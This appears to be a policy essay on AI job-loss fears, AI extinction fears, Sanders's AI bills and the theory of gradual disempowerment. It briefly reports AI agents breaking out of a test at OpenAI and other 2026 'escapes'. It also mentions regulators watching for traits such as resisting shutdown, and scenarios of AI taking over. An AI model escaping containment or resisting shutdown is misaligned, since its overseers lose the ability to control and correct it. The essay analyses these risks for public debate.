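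Other writers on the left take a similar position. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI clearly poses a risk of several kinds of catastrophe, whether or not it leads to extinction, and asks why private companies should have such power. The article takes the companies at their word but draws the opposite conclusion from the one Seymour thinks they want.

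### Are the people giving them insincere?

The claim that insiders are lying has the least support, and some of the critics have dropped it. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger "really believe all they say". Hart-Landsberg thinks no one can know whether the heads of the companies believe their own claims or make them to keep money coming in. Coxon gave up his job, so he is unlikely to be promoting his former employer. He also said that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than they do to the press, whereas a publicity campaign would require them to express more in public. This is only one man's account, but he was in a position to hear those private conversations.

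The suspicion is still understandable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that critics hear either hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story the industry itself has imposed.

Coxon's resignation doesn't rule out a subtler version of the charge, that a belief can spread through a company because it is convenient, even if everyone there holds it honestly. People who think they are saving the world will work long hours and forgive their employer a good deal. Phillips has a good answer to this, which is that many of those who want stronger precautions are academics, regulators and whistleblowers, and a central banker has no AI company to justify. But people who don't take the industry's money can still share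 its ideas. Seymour traces the fear partly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long discussed the probability of doom. Its members work both inside and outside the companies.

A company's interest in a claim does not settle whether the claim is true. If Anthropic would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of the danger. The listener would need other evidence, such as what AI systems do in tests run by outsiders.

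The same rule applies to unions. Yale's clerical workers published their report on automation during contract talks, and the Teamsters, who call driverless trucks unsafe, have jobs to protect. Their interest is a good reason to check their claims, but it does not refute them. If it did, employers could dismiss any complaint a worker made.

AI companies gain from seeming powerful, but they also sell to hospitals and banks, which want to hear that the product is safe. Extinction warnings would also be risky advertising, because Sanders now quotes them in support of banning what the companies are trying to build.

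### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

This charge can be valid even if the warnings are true and sincere. Bender and Hanna made it in Scientific American in 2023, naming wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat of AI, rather than an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". They also listed wage theft through the software some employers use to manage staff.

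In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that people have become so fixed on a future superintelligence that they forget what flawed software is doing now, though he doesn't dismiss the future danger. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot falsely reported that it included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft had already taken off when officials noticed the error and called off the operation. Marcetic also blames AI for choices of target in Gaza and Iran, and for students who no longer learn to think.

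His best example partly undermines the contrast. He says a war between the United States and China could go nuclear and threaten human survival. If so, a present harm from a mediocre chatbot came close to being an existential one, and people who worry about extinction have good reason to care about it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, analysed the premises of the argument that extinction warnings distract from AI's immediate harms and found the argument largely unsupported. Attention to those harms had not fallen as talk of extinction spread, and in some cases it had grown. Only an experiment can show whether attention would have grown faster without the warnings.

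*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with its opening text. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

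The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. Because the researchers tested many hypotheses, some results would look significant by chance, so the last column shows whether each result is still significant after correcting for this.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
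| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. If they had distracted people from immediate harms, the other ratings should have fallen, but mostly they rose slightly or stayed about the same. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every outcome instead of one picked at random. Its figures imply that any real fall was probably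 smaller than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

People ranked job losses among the most pressing harms, even those who had just read about human extinction. Union organisers therefore have little reason to fear that members who hear about superintelligence will stop caring about their jobs.

The experiments have limits. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and balanced the sample for politics and gender but did not draw it at random from the population. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage. All three experiments date from the first half of 2024, long before the first break-ins by AI agents.

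A bigger gap is that people can rate every danger highly, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi, saying their finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Phillips cites the AI Security Institute as a reputable body that takes catastrophic risk seriously, and mentions that it used to evaluate ethical concerns. To Bender and Hanna, moving a public agency's staff from ethical questions to catastrophic risks looks like a distraction. The move might still be right if the catastrophic risks are greater, but surveys of the public can't show how an institution should divide its budget between the two.

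### Who fears what

White-collar workers now fear replacement more than manual and service workers do, although earlier waves of automation mainly threatened routine manual work. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Among white-collar workers, 40 per cent thought AI at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers.

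"Somewhat likely" is a low threshold, and 57 per cent of the white-collar workers thought replacement unlikely. The totals also combine four very different countries. The Indian participants answered online, were unusually educated, with 84 per cent in white-collar jobs, and were more concerned about automation than people elsewhere, so they may account for part of the gap. Google DeepMind, an AI company, supported the survey. Still, the pattern fits what researchers have found about which tasks AI can do, and the fear appears in the kinds of office work where American unions are weakest.

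Jacobs found that workers stand to lose more than pay. About 74 per cent of those he could classify valued their job mainly for its purpose, its company or its status. A fifth of workers said they would not give up their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary. Such people would feel robbed even if they received the severance pay and retraining funds that many unions bargain for. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a friend describes a software engineer who still has his job but dreads colleagues asking why he doesn't "just give it to Claude", and minds that they no longer treat him as an authority.

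In June 2024, the Americans in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment rated existential outcomes as clearly less likely than immediate harms, but about equally serious if they happened. Most people at that time seem to have thought extinction would be terrible but probably wouldn't happen. The escapes and resignations of 2026 may have changed some minds.

### What the two fears share

Someone can fear job loss without fearing extinction, or the reverse, but the two fears rest on similar kinds of belief. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break each opinion into its premises, then compared optimists with pessimists on the same subject. Where the two sides clashed, the researchers used the models to identify the root of the disagreement, meaning a disputed premise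 that either stood alone or, if settled, would also settle other disagreements.

| Root of the disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% |
| What will happen | 26% | 48% |
| What is true now | 19% | 8% |
| What is desirable | 11% | 7% |

In the debates over extinction and jobs, people disagree mostly about causes and forecasts, and much less about values. Two of the guests, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how gradually AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio expect AI to eliminate some jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread, whether the damage will repair itself, and what society owes to people who lose out.

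Koçak and colleagues compare the two sides within each debate, not the fear of replacement with the fear of extinction. But the arguments they collected suggest that pessimists about work and pessimists about extinction both think the past is no longer a reliable guide. On extinction, LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to dangerous technology, and Yampolskiy answers that extinction allows no second attempt. On work, optimists argue that new jobs have always replaced old ones, and pessimists answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks, whereas AI takes over thinking itself, so displaced workers will have no other work to move into.

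Evidence that AI can do more kinds of mental work strengthens both arguments, but they make different assumptions about who controls AI. Yampolskiy's argument requires people to lose control of it, while Dalio's requires owners to stay in control and keep most of the profit. Evidence that owners can control AI therefore weakens Yampolskiy's argument but not Dalio's.

Values play a small part in the podcast, but its guests are mostly experts and technology executives, so the same may not be true of workers. Illustrators who think a machine-made picture is not art, or an engineer who misses being needed, have objections that no forecast could settle. The shared premise also leaves out part of the labour side. A worker who does not believe that AI thinks, or ever will, can still fear that the gains will go to owners, and Bender and Hanna's readers can worry about their wages while rejecting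 everything Yampolskiy says.

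## Bernie Sanders: from job losses to a ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont and former presidential candidate, fears that AI will enrich its owners at workers' expense and that people will lose control of it. In October 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. Eleven months later he introduced a bill to stop companies from building AI that could wipe out humanity. He blames the same few owners for both dangers, but most of his remedies for one danger would do little to reduce the other.

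### Where the 100 million came from

The number comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), by the minority staff of the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions (HELP), on which Sanders was the leading minority member. His staff asked ChatGPT to predict which tasks AI and automation could perform, using federal job descriptions from across the economy, and then converted its answers into estimates of jobs lost over ten years. By this estimate, AI and automation would replace 89 per cent of fast food and counter workers, 64 per cent of accountants, 54 per cent of software developers, 47 per cent of lorry drivers and 40 per cent of registered nurses.

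The total is more than half of all American jobs, and it comes from ChatGPT's reading of job descriptions. Nobody tested whether a machine could do the tasks or asked what it would cost. Even if ChatGPT judged every task correctly, employers might not cut jobs in proportion. If software took over two fifths of nurses' tasks, a hospital could dismiss two fifths of its nurses, or keep them all and treat more patients. The total also leaves out new jobs, though the staff argue that machines might take those as well. The table of results lists a predicted loss of exactly 3,310,372 fast food and counter jobs, which is more precise than a ten-year forecast can be.

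The staff acknowledged much of this, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that the analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". They described it as one possible future, in which companies push ahead aggressively. The estimate is a rough guide to which jobs contain tasks that a machine might do, but it can't be used to predict how many people will be out of work in 2035. The Stanford payroll study found no widespread job losses by June 2026, though that was less than a year into the ten-year period the estimate covers.

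The report has better evidence about what companies want. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, told investors it could cut its customers' driver costs by 24 to 40 per cent, and listed "no workers compensation" among the advantages. Matthew Barnett, who had argued against siding with the artists, co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that added up everything workers earn and called the potential market "absurdly large". These are sales pitches, so they may exaggerate what the products can do, but both companies make clear that the money for them would come from workers' wages.

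The staff wrote in the report that software engineers used to train their replacements but are now creating replacements "who in turn could create their own replacements". The staff treated this as a threat to jobs. People who fear superintelligence, the subject of Sanders's later bill, worry about the same process because each generation of AI could be harder to control than the last.

### A shorter week and a robot tax

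The report's remedies are mostly about sharing the gains from AI:

- a 32-hour week with no loss of pay
- a "robot tax" on large companies that use AI and automation, with the money going to workers it harms
- at least 20 per cent of the stock in large companies for their workers, who would also elect at least 45 per cent of the board
- severance pay in company stock for people laid off because of AI
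- a duty on companies to report when automation is the reason for a layoff
- an end to tax breaks that favour machines over staff, which the report says would raise about $1.5 trillion in ten years

It also calls for stronger unions, guaranteed pensions, paid family leave and a ban on companies buying back their own stock. Sanders had campaigned for stronger unions and labour laws long before ChatGPT existed, and someone who expects AI to replace nobody could still support most of these measures. The programme therefore depends less on the 100 million figure than the report's title suggests.

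The shorter week could work against the other proposals. A worker who earns $1,000 for 40 hours costs $25 an hour, but at 32 hours the same pay comes to $31.25. If the employer still needs people, it must hire more of them to cover the same hours. If it can buy a machine instead, the higher hourly cost gives it more reason to do so. A high enough robot tax would cancel this out, but the report does not propose a rate.

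Nothing on the list would limit what AI companies may build.

### A moratorium with conditions

Sanders was already thinking about more than jobs. Some months after he began the committee's inquiry, he wrote in a Guardian op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, of a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in Berkeley, at the offices of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares runs. The two men wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states their view of superintelligence.

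On 25 March Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to stop the building of AI data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) cites both job losses and existential risk as reasons for the moratorium. It quotes Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out". It also quotes a 2023 open letter's questions about whether to "automate away all the jobs" and "risk loss of control of our civilization".

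The bill covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Companies could neither build new ones nor upgrade old ones until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
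- workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them
- new data centres create union jobs, do not raise household electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, and have the consent of the communities around them

The moratorium has no end date and would last until one of those laws expressly ended it, so AI companies would have a reason to want Congress to act. To discourage companies from moving abroad, the bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws to prevent AI from displacing workers, so the ban would apply almost everywhere.

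The conditions are weaker than they look, because the bill does not define "policies" to prevent displacement. The word could cover anything from a retraining course to a ban on replacing staff. A later Congress could also end the moratorium without meeting the conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The conditions are best read as a list of what Sanders would demand in return for letting construction resume.

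The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reported that one expert forecaster put its chance of passing at "less than zero".

Three weeks after introducing the moratorium bill, Sanders held a press conference with the heads of several large unions. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* lists Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers and the presidents of both national teachers' unions. The reported remarks were about work. Sanders accused Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others of wanting to "replace human workers", according to Axios, and Fain called for a 32-hour week. Shuler said that racing to advance AI without protections for people was "reckless and dangerous", words an AI safety campaigner could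 also have used. By June, however, Shuler was rejecting the moratorium because the AFL-CIO's member unions disagree about data centres.

### The ban on superintelligence

In August, after AI agents had broken out of a test at OpenAI, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause. He warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not, Common Dreams reported. On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

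According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or one capable of destroying humanity, or stripping it of power, through its own plan. The bill would ban building or deploying either kind. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, set a lower bar for the first kind, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks.

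The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The department would watch for dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and supervise their removal. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", and people could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

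The September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not mention jobs. The 2025 report had been entirely about workers and the moratorium bill partly about them, so the subject had dropped out of Sanders's main AI bill within a year.

The best objection to the bill concerns its clause on "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Yet the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their account, the leading models would already be illegal under the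 bill. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

The bill's wording makes the objection hard to answer. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, so the sponsors could not easily argue that the first trait describes only future systems. They might reply that they want to stop these systems, but then they should state openly that a bill named for superintelligence also bans products people already use. If they want only to stop AI from designing its successors, they could define that and ban it. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against such self-improvement and thought it might win some Republican votes. But when asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

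ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, opposes the ban outright. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that banning advances would be "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Forgoing those benefits would be a real loss, which grows with the length of the pause and the number of systems the ban covers. But this objection does not address Sanders's claim that nobody yet knows how to control such systems, and families would not benefit from medical advances if the AI that produced them killed them.

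### Do the two fears fit together?

Sanders connects job losses and superintelligence through the question of who decides. In his office's announcement of the jobs report, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, he blamed the "same handful of oligarchs" who he said had rigged the economy for decades. When he announced the superintelligence bill, he said that the future of humanity could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that he took up the cause before others in Washington because preventing superintelligence comes down to resisting unaccountable billionaires, which he has done throughout his career.

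The argument works well as a complaint about power, because the public did not vote to automate call centres or to build superintelligence, and a few companies are pressing ahead with both. It works less well as an account of the dangers. If an AI company adopted the 2025 report's proposals in full, its staff would own a fifth of the stock and elect nearly half the board. The company would probably treat its workers better, but it could still lose control of a model, because changing who owns a model does not make it safer. Owning stock would also give the staff a financial reason to keep building.

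Sanders's proposal for a public fund raises the same problem on a national scale. In summer 2026 he proposed that the government hold a stake in AI companies and use it to pay Americans $1,000 a year (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). If the payments depended on the companies' profits, every voter would gain a small financial interest in their growth while Sanders was asking voters to support a pause. He could answer that existing AI is profitable enough to pay for the fund. But the government may also find it harder to shut down part of an industry in which it holds a stake.

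The table compares what his main measures would do about each fear.

| Measure | Replacement by today's AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Makes it more expensive and helps those who lose out | Little effect, since a rich developer can pay |
| 32-hour week | Spreads the remaining work but raises the hourly cost of staff | None |
| Data-centre moratorium | Leaves existing systems running, but demands job protections before construction resumes | Slows the training of larger models and demands review before release |
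| Superintelligence ban | Depends on whether the "precursor" clause covers current models | Bans the systems people fear most, if officials can detect them |

The ban would not stop current AI systems from replacing workers if the precursor clause applied only to future systems. But if the clause also covers today's leading models, as Reason believes, companies would have to give those models up, and some employers would need to rehire staff. The bill would then be the strongest job protection Sanders has proposed, though it would do little for taxi drivers or illustrators, who compete with narrow systems.

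The moratorium comes closest to serving both labour groups and people who fear extinction, because its conditions cover jobs and safety. But each group has reason to worry that the other will accept a deal that neglects its concerns. If the companies offered generous job protections in return for weak safety reviews, labour groups might accept and people who fear extinction would object. Unions would gain little from a deal that paired strict safety reviews with weak job protections.

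### Objections from allies

Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". He said many people in the labour movement see AI as the latest form of automation or surveillance technology, which management already uses to replace workers and worsen their conditions. People who think AI companies exaggerate what the technology can do will dislike hearing an ally repeat the companies' most dramatic claim, that it could cause human extinction.

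Merchant knows this movement well, but he did not say how many people feel this alienation. The union presidents still came in April, three weeks after Sanders warned at a press conference that AI could affect humanity's "very survival". The alienation may be stronger among writers and organisers who follow the argument about hype than among union members.

Some people in AI safety worry instead that extinction risk will be dropped. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a popular movement trying to address everyone's concerns could end up dropping extinction, the one that ought to be central. Sanders's record so far suggests otherwise, since he kept extinction in his bills and dropped jobs. But no bill has yet reached the stage where its sponsors must decide what to give up. Voters support a slowdown in data-centre construction for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, so a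 compromise could easily keep the rules on water and electricity bills and lose the rest.

### Hawley's two bills

The fear of job losses extends beyond the left. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator from Missouri, was asked in February 2026 about the risks of AI and put Americans losing access to paid work "at the top of the list". He has joined Mark Warner, a moderate Democrat from Virginia, on a bill that would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

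The bill could replace ChatGPT's guesses with figures from employers, though it would not save anyone's job. Sanders's staff similarly proposed that companies disclose layoffs due to automation. A count would be useful only if it included posts that employers leave empty, because the losses at Yale and among young graduates came mainly from reduced hiring. Employers would also have to say whether AI was the cause, and they may have reason to slant their answers, such as crediting AI to impress investors or blaming the economy because they fear a strike.

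Requiring reports on AI's effects on jobs appeals to Republicans who would never vote for a robot tax. Senator Marsha Blackburn included a section on such reporting in a draft bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* act, whose full title also refers to ending "regulatory interstate chaos". The AFL-CIO, which wants AI laws in every state, would probably support the reporting section but strongly oppose the effort to end that "chaos".

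Hawley also worries about loss of control, and he introduced a bill on it before Sanders did. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* records that the bill went to the commerce committee on 29 September 2025, a week before Sanders published his report on jobs. Developers of the most powerful AI would have to submit it to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers who refused could not deploy their AI and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The programme would also cover how the government might intervene if AI approached superintelligence, according to a summary by LegisTrack.

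Hawley's bill would require these systems to be tested before release, while Sanders's would ban superintelligent ones. Hawley keeps jobs and loss of control in separate bills, so a senator who thinks the extinction risk is hype can still vote to count layoffs. The moratorium combines the two issues, which gives both causes more bargaining power but requires every supporter to accept both.

### What Sanders can do in January

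On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Only the president can declare one, so his declaration had no legal force, and no vote followed. In the speech he again raised job losses alongside extinction, warning of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs". *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reported that he planned to cite the fears of Hinton and of Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field.

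Sanders acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". That argument is stronger for extinction than for job losses, because extinction is irreversible and even a modest chance of it may justify a ban with serious drawbacks. A company that replaces too many people can hire some of them back, as Klarna did, so the case for protecting jobs depends on how many people are likely to lose them and what drawbacks the protection would have.

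The public may be more receptive than it was in 2024, when Americans rated extinction clearly less likely than AI's immediate harms. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. "Moderate" is vague, and the poll does not show what people would give up to reduce the risk.

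Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the superintelligence bill in January. The first version had not advanced since it reached the commerce committee in September. President Trump could veto a new one, and his administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Sanders is due to chair the committee on health, education, labour and pensions again, so he will be able to call AI executives to hearings about jobs. But if the new bill goes to the commerce committee like the old one, he will not control whether it gets a hearing.

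## Gradual disempowerment: replacement as a route to losing control

Sanders connects job losses with superintelligence by blaming the same owners for both. Some researchers see a closer connection, arguing that replacing enough workers would itself cause humanity to lose control of its future, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They count it as an existential risk because they think people would lose their influence permanently and everywhere, and might then die out.

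Gradual disempowerment begins with what unions fear, an employer choosing a machine over a person. The argument doesn't assume that machines have secret goals, so a reader who agrees with Richard Seymour that language models don't want anything could still accept it.

### Why institutions look after people

People steer governments and companies deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because institutions cannot run without them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep them healthy and educated whatever its leaders think of them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens both kinds of influence.

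David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and used to lead a team at Anthropic. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He attributed democracy more to competition than to moral progress, since countries that educated and freed their citizens built stronger economies and armies.

The claim that being needed protects people oversimplifies history. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved and still treated them atrociously. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work, so the argument depends heavily on whether workers can still strike.

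AI would remove the need for people in one institution after another. Companies would need fewer staff. Governments would collect less tax from wages and more from the owners of AI, and could eventually run ministries and armies with few people. AI would also produce more of what people read and watch, and increasingly shape their opinions, including those about AI.

Competition would make it hard for employers and countries to avoid replacing workers. An employer who kept staff out of loyalty would have higher costs than its rivals, and a country that slowed automation might fall behind its neighbours. The Pro-Human Declaration calls this a "race to replace". Each decision could look sensible to the person making it, so the result could come about without anyone wanting it.

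By the time people wanted to reverse the change, they might no longer be able to. Their strikes would disrupt very little, the government would no longer depend on taxes from their wages, and the officials who knew how to do the work without AI would have retired. This could all happen without any AI disobeying an order, so aligning AI with its owner's wishes would not prevent it.

### What a strike can stop

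A hypothetical company processes insurance claims for other firms at $100 each. Its 1,000 staff handle 9,000 claims a day and managers using simple software handle another 1,000, so a staff walkout would stop 90 per cent of the work.

A few years later the company has bought AI systems and won enough new business to process 45,000 claims a day. The same 1,000 people still handle 9,000 of them, so a walkout stops only 20 per cent.

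| Per day | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Income | $1.0 million | $4.5 million |
| Wages | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Other costs, which continue during a strike | $0.4 million | $3.0 million |
| Normal profit | $0.3 million | $1.2 million |
| Result during a strike | $0.3 million loss | $0.6 million profit |

In both cases, the strike costs the company $600,000 a day, because it loses $900,000 in income and saves $300,000 on wages. Before AI, that pushes the company into a loss, so it has to settle before its money runs out. After AI, it can hold out until the strikers run out of money.

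No one in this union has lost a job or taken a pay cut. Employment statistics measure how many people are working, not how much work would stop if they left, so a union could lose most of its power years before mass unemployment appeared. The Stanford payroll study found that employment had held up as of June 2026, which is reassuring about jobs but doesn't show that workers could still win a long strike.

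Pay could even rise in the meantime. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that workers in all twelve industrialised economies it examined receive a larger share of national income than would maximise wages. Technology that reduced labour's share would therefore raise wages. But the paper warns of "political economy perils" if workers own little of the capital that earns the rest of national income. A union that judged its position by its members' pay would miss this danger.

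The 20 per cent figure assumes that the AI can finish its claims without the staff. If the law required a person to sign every payment, a few dozen signatories could stop all 45,000. A rule requiring human approval can therefore preserve the power to strike, as the East Coast dockworkers' staffing rules do.

### Governments that live on oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply similar reasoning to governments in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays. A state that depends on taxing its citizens gains when they become more productive, so it builds schools, roads and courts, whereas one that depends on oil can neglect them as long as it can export its oil. Economists call the poor results the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect governments that depend on taxes from a few AI companies to be tempted to neglect these public goods too.

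Drago and Laine answer the claim that some jobs will always be safe because customers want a human. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, but Drago and Laine ask who would pay for the school if an educated population no longer earned the state anything.

They quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that shows how enormously oil states vary. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 a person each year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

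Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, and mining about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's. If rich countries come to depend on corporate taxes as heavily as these countries depend on resources, they say, the "intelligence curse" is taking hold. But the share alone predicts very little, because Norway and Congo get nearly the same share from resources, and Norway is among the best places in the world to live while Congo is among the poorest.

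Drago and Laine credit Norway's success to its institutions, since it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Statistical research also offers some reassurance about established democracies. According to *The Political Resource Curse*, existing theories imply that resource money keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but does not necessarily endanger democracies. Its data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 support the claim about autocracies. However, the comparison with AI depends on whether a government's reliance on non-tax revenue undermines democracy. Prichard, Salardi and Segal point out in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* that most studies never tested this because the revenue data were too poor.

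There is also good reason to think the curse could be stronger with AI than with oil. An oil state still needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, and its rulers know that the oil will run out. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace the soldiers and officials too, and AI does not run out. But because of these differences, no oil state can show what would happen with AI.

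### Could voters tax the machines?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that even if AI systems earned their own wages, governments could easily tax that income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

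The treatment of pensioners supports this view. Most of them no longer work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But younger people pay for much of this spending, and they accept it partly because they expect pensions themselves. No democracy has yet supported nearly all of its people this way.

Duvenaud doubts that the vote would be enough. He told Wiblin that every politician will promise to protect jobs, but that competition with other countries will leave them no workable way to slow automation. He also expects governments to restrict protest. Most people today are too busy to block roads all day, but he thinks that if 30 or 40 per cent had no job, a state that allowed today's forms of protest would collapse. In the version of the interview published by 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that produced it, he describes citizens as "full-time activists"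 who can only get richer by persuading the government to give their group more.

Drago and Laine likewise think that a state that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind states that did not. They probably overstate the risk, since high-tax and low-tax countries have competed for decades without the high-tax ones collapsing. The pressure would be greater if military strength depended on how much each country spent on AI.

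*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) it processes. It argues that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) presents a formal model that is not about AI but helps explain the urgency. In the model, an elite shares just enough with everyone else to prevent a revolt. No revolt happens, but the threat of one keeps the elite sharing. That threat comes and goes, so promises made while it is strong are worth little later unless voting rights or constitutional guarantees lock them in. If autonomous drones and constant surveillance made revolt hopeless, the elite in this model could share much less. Drago and Laine expect this in autocracies, and think democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse.

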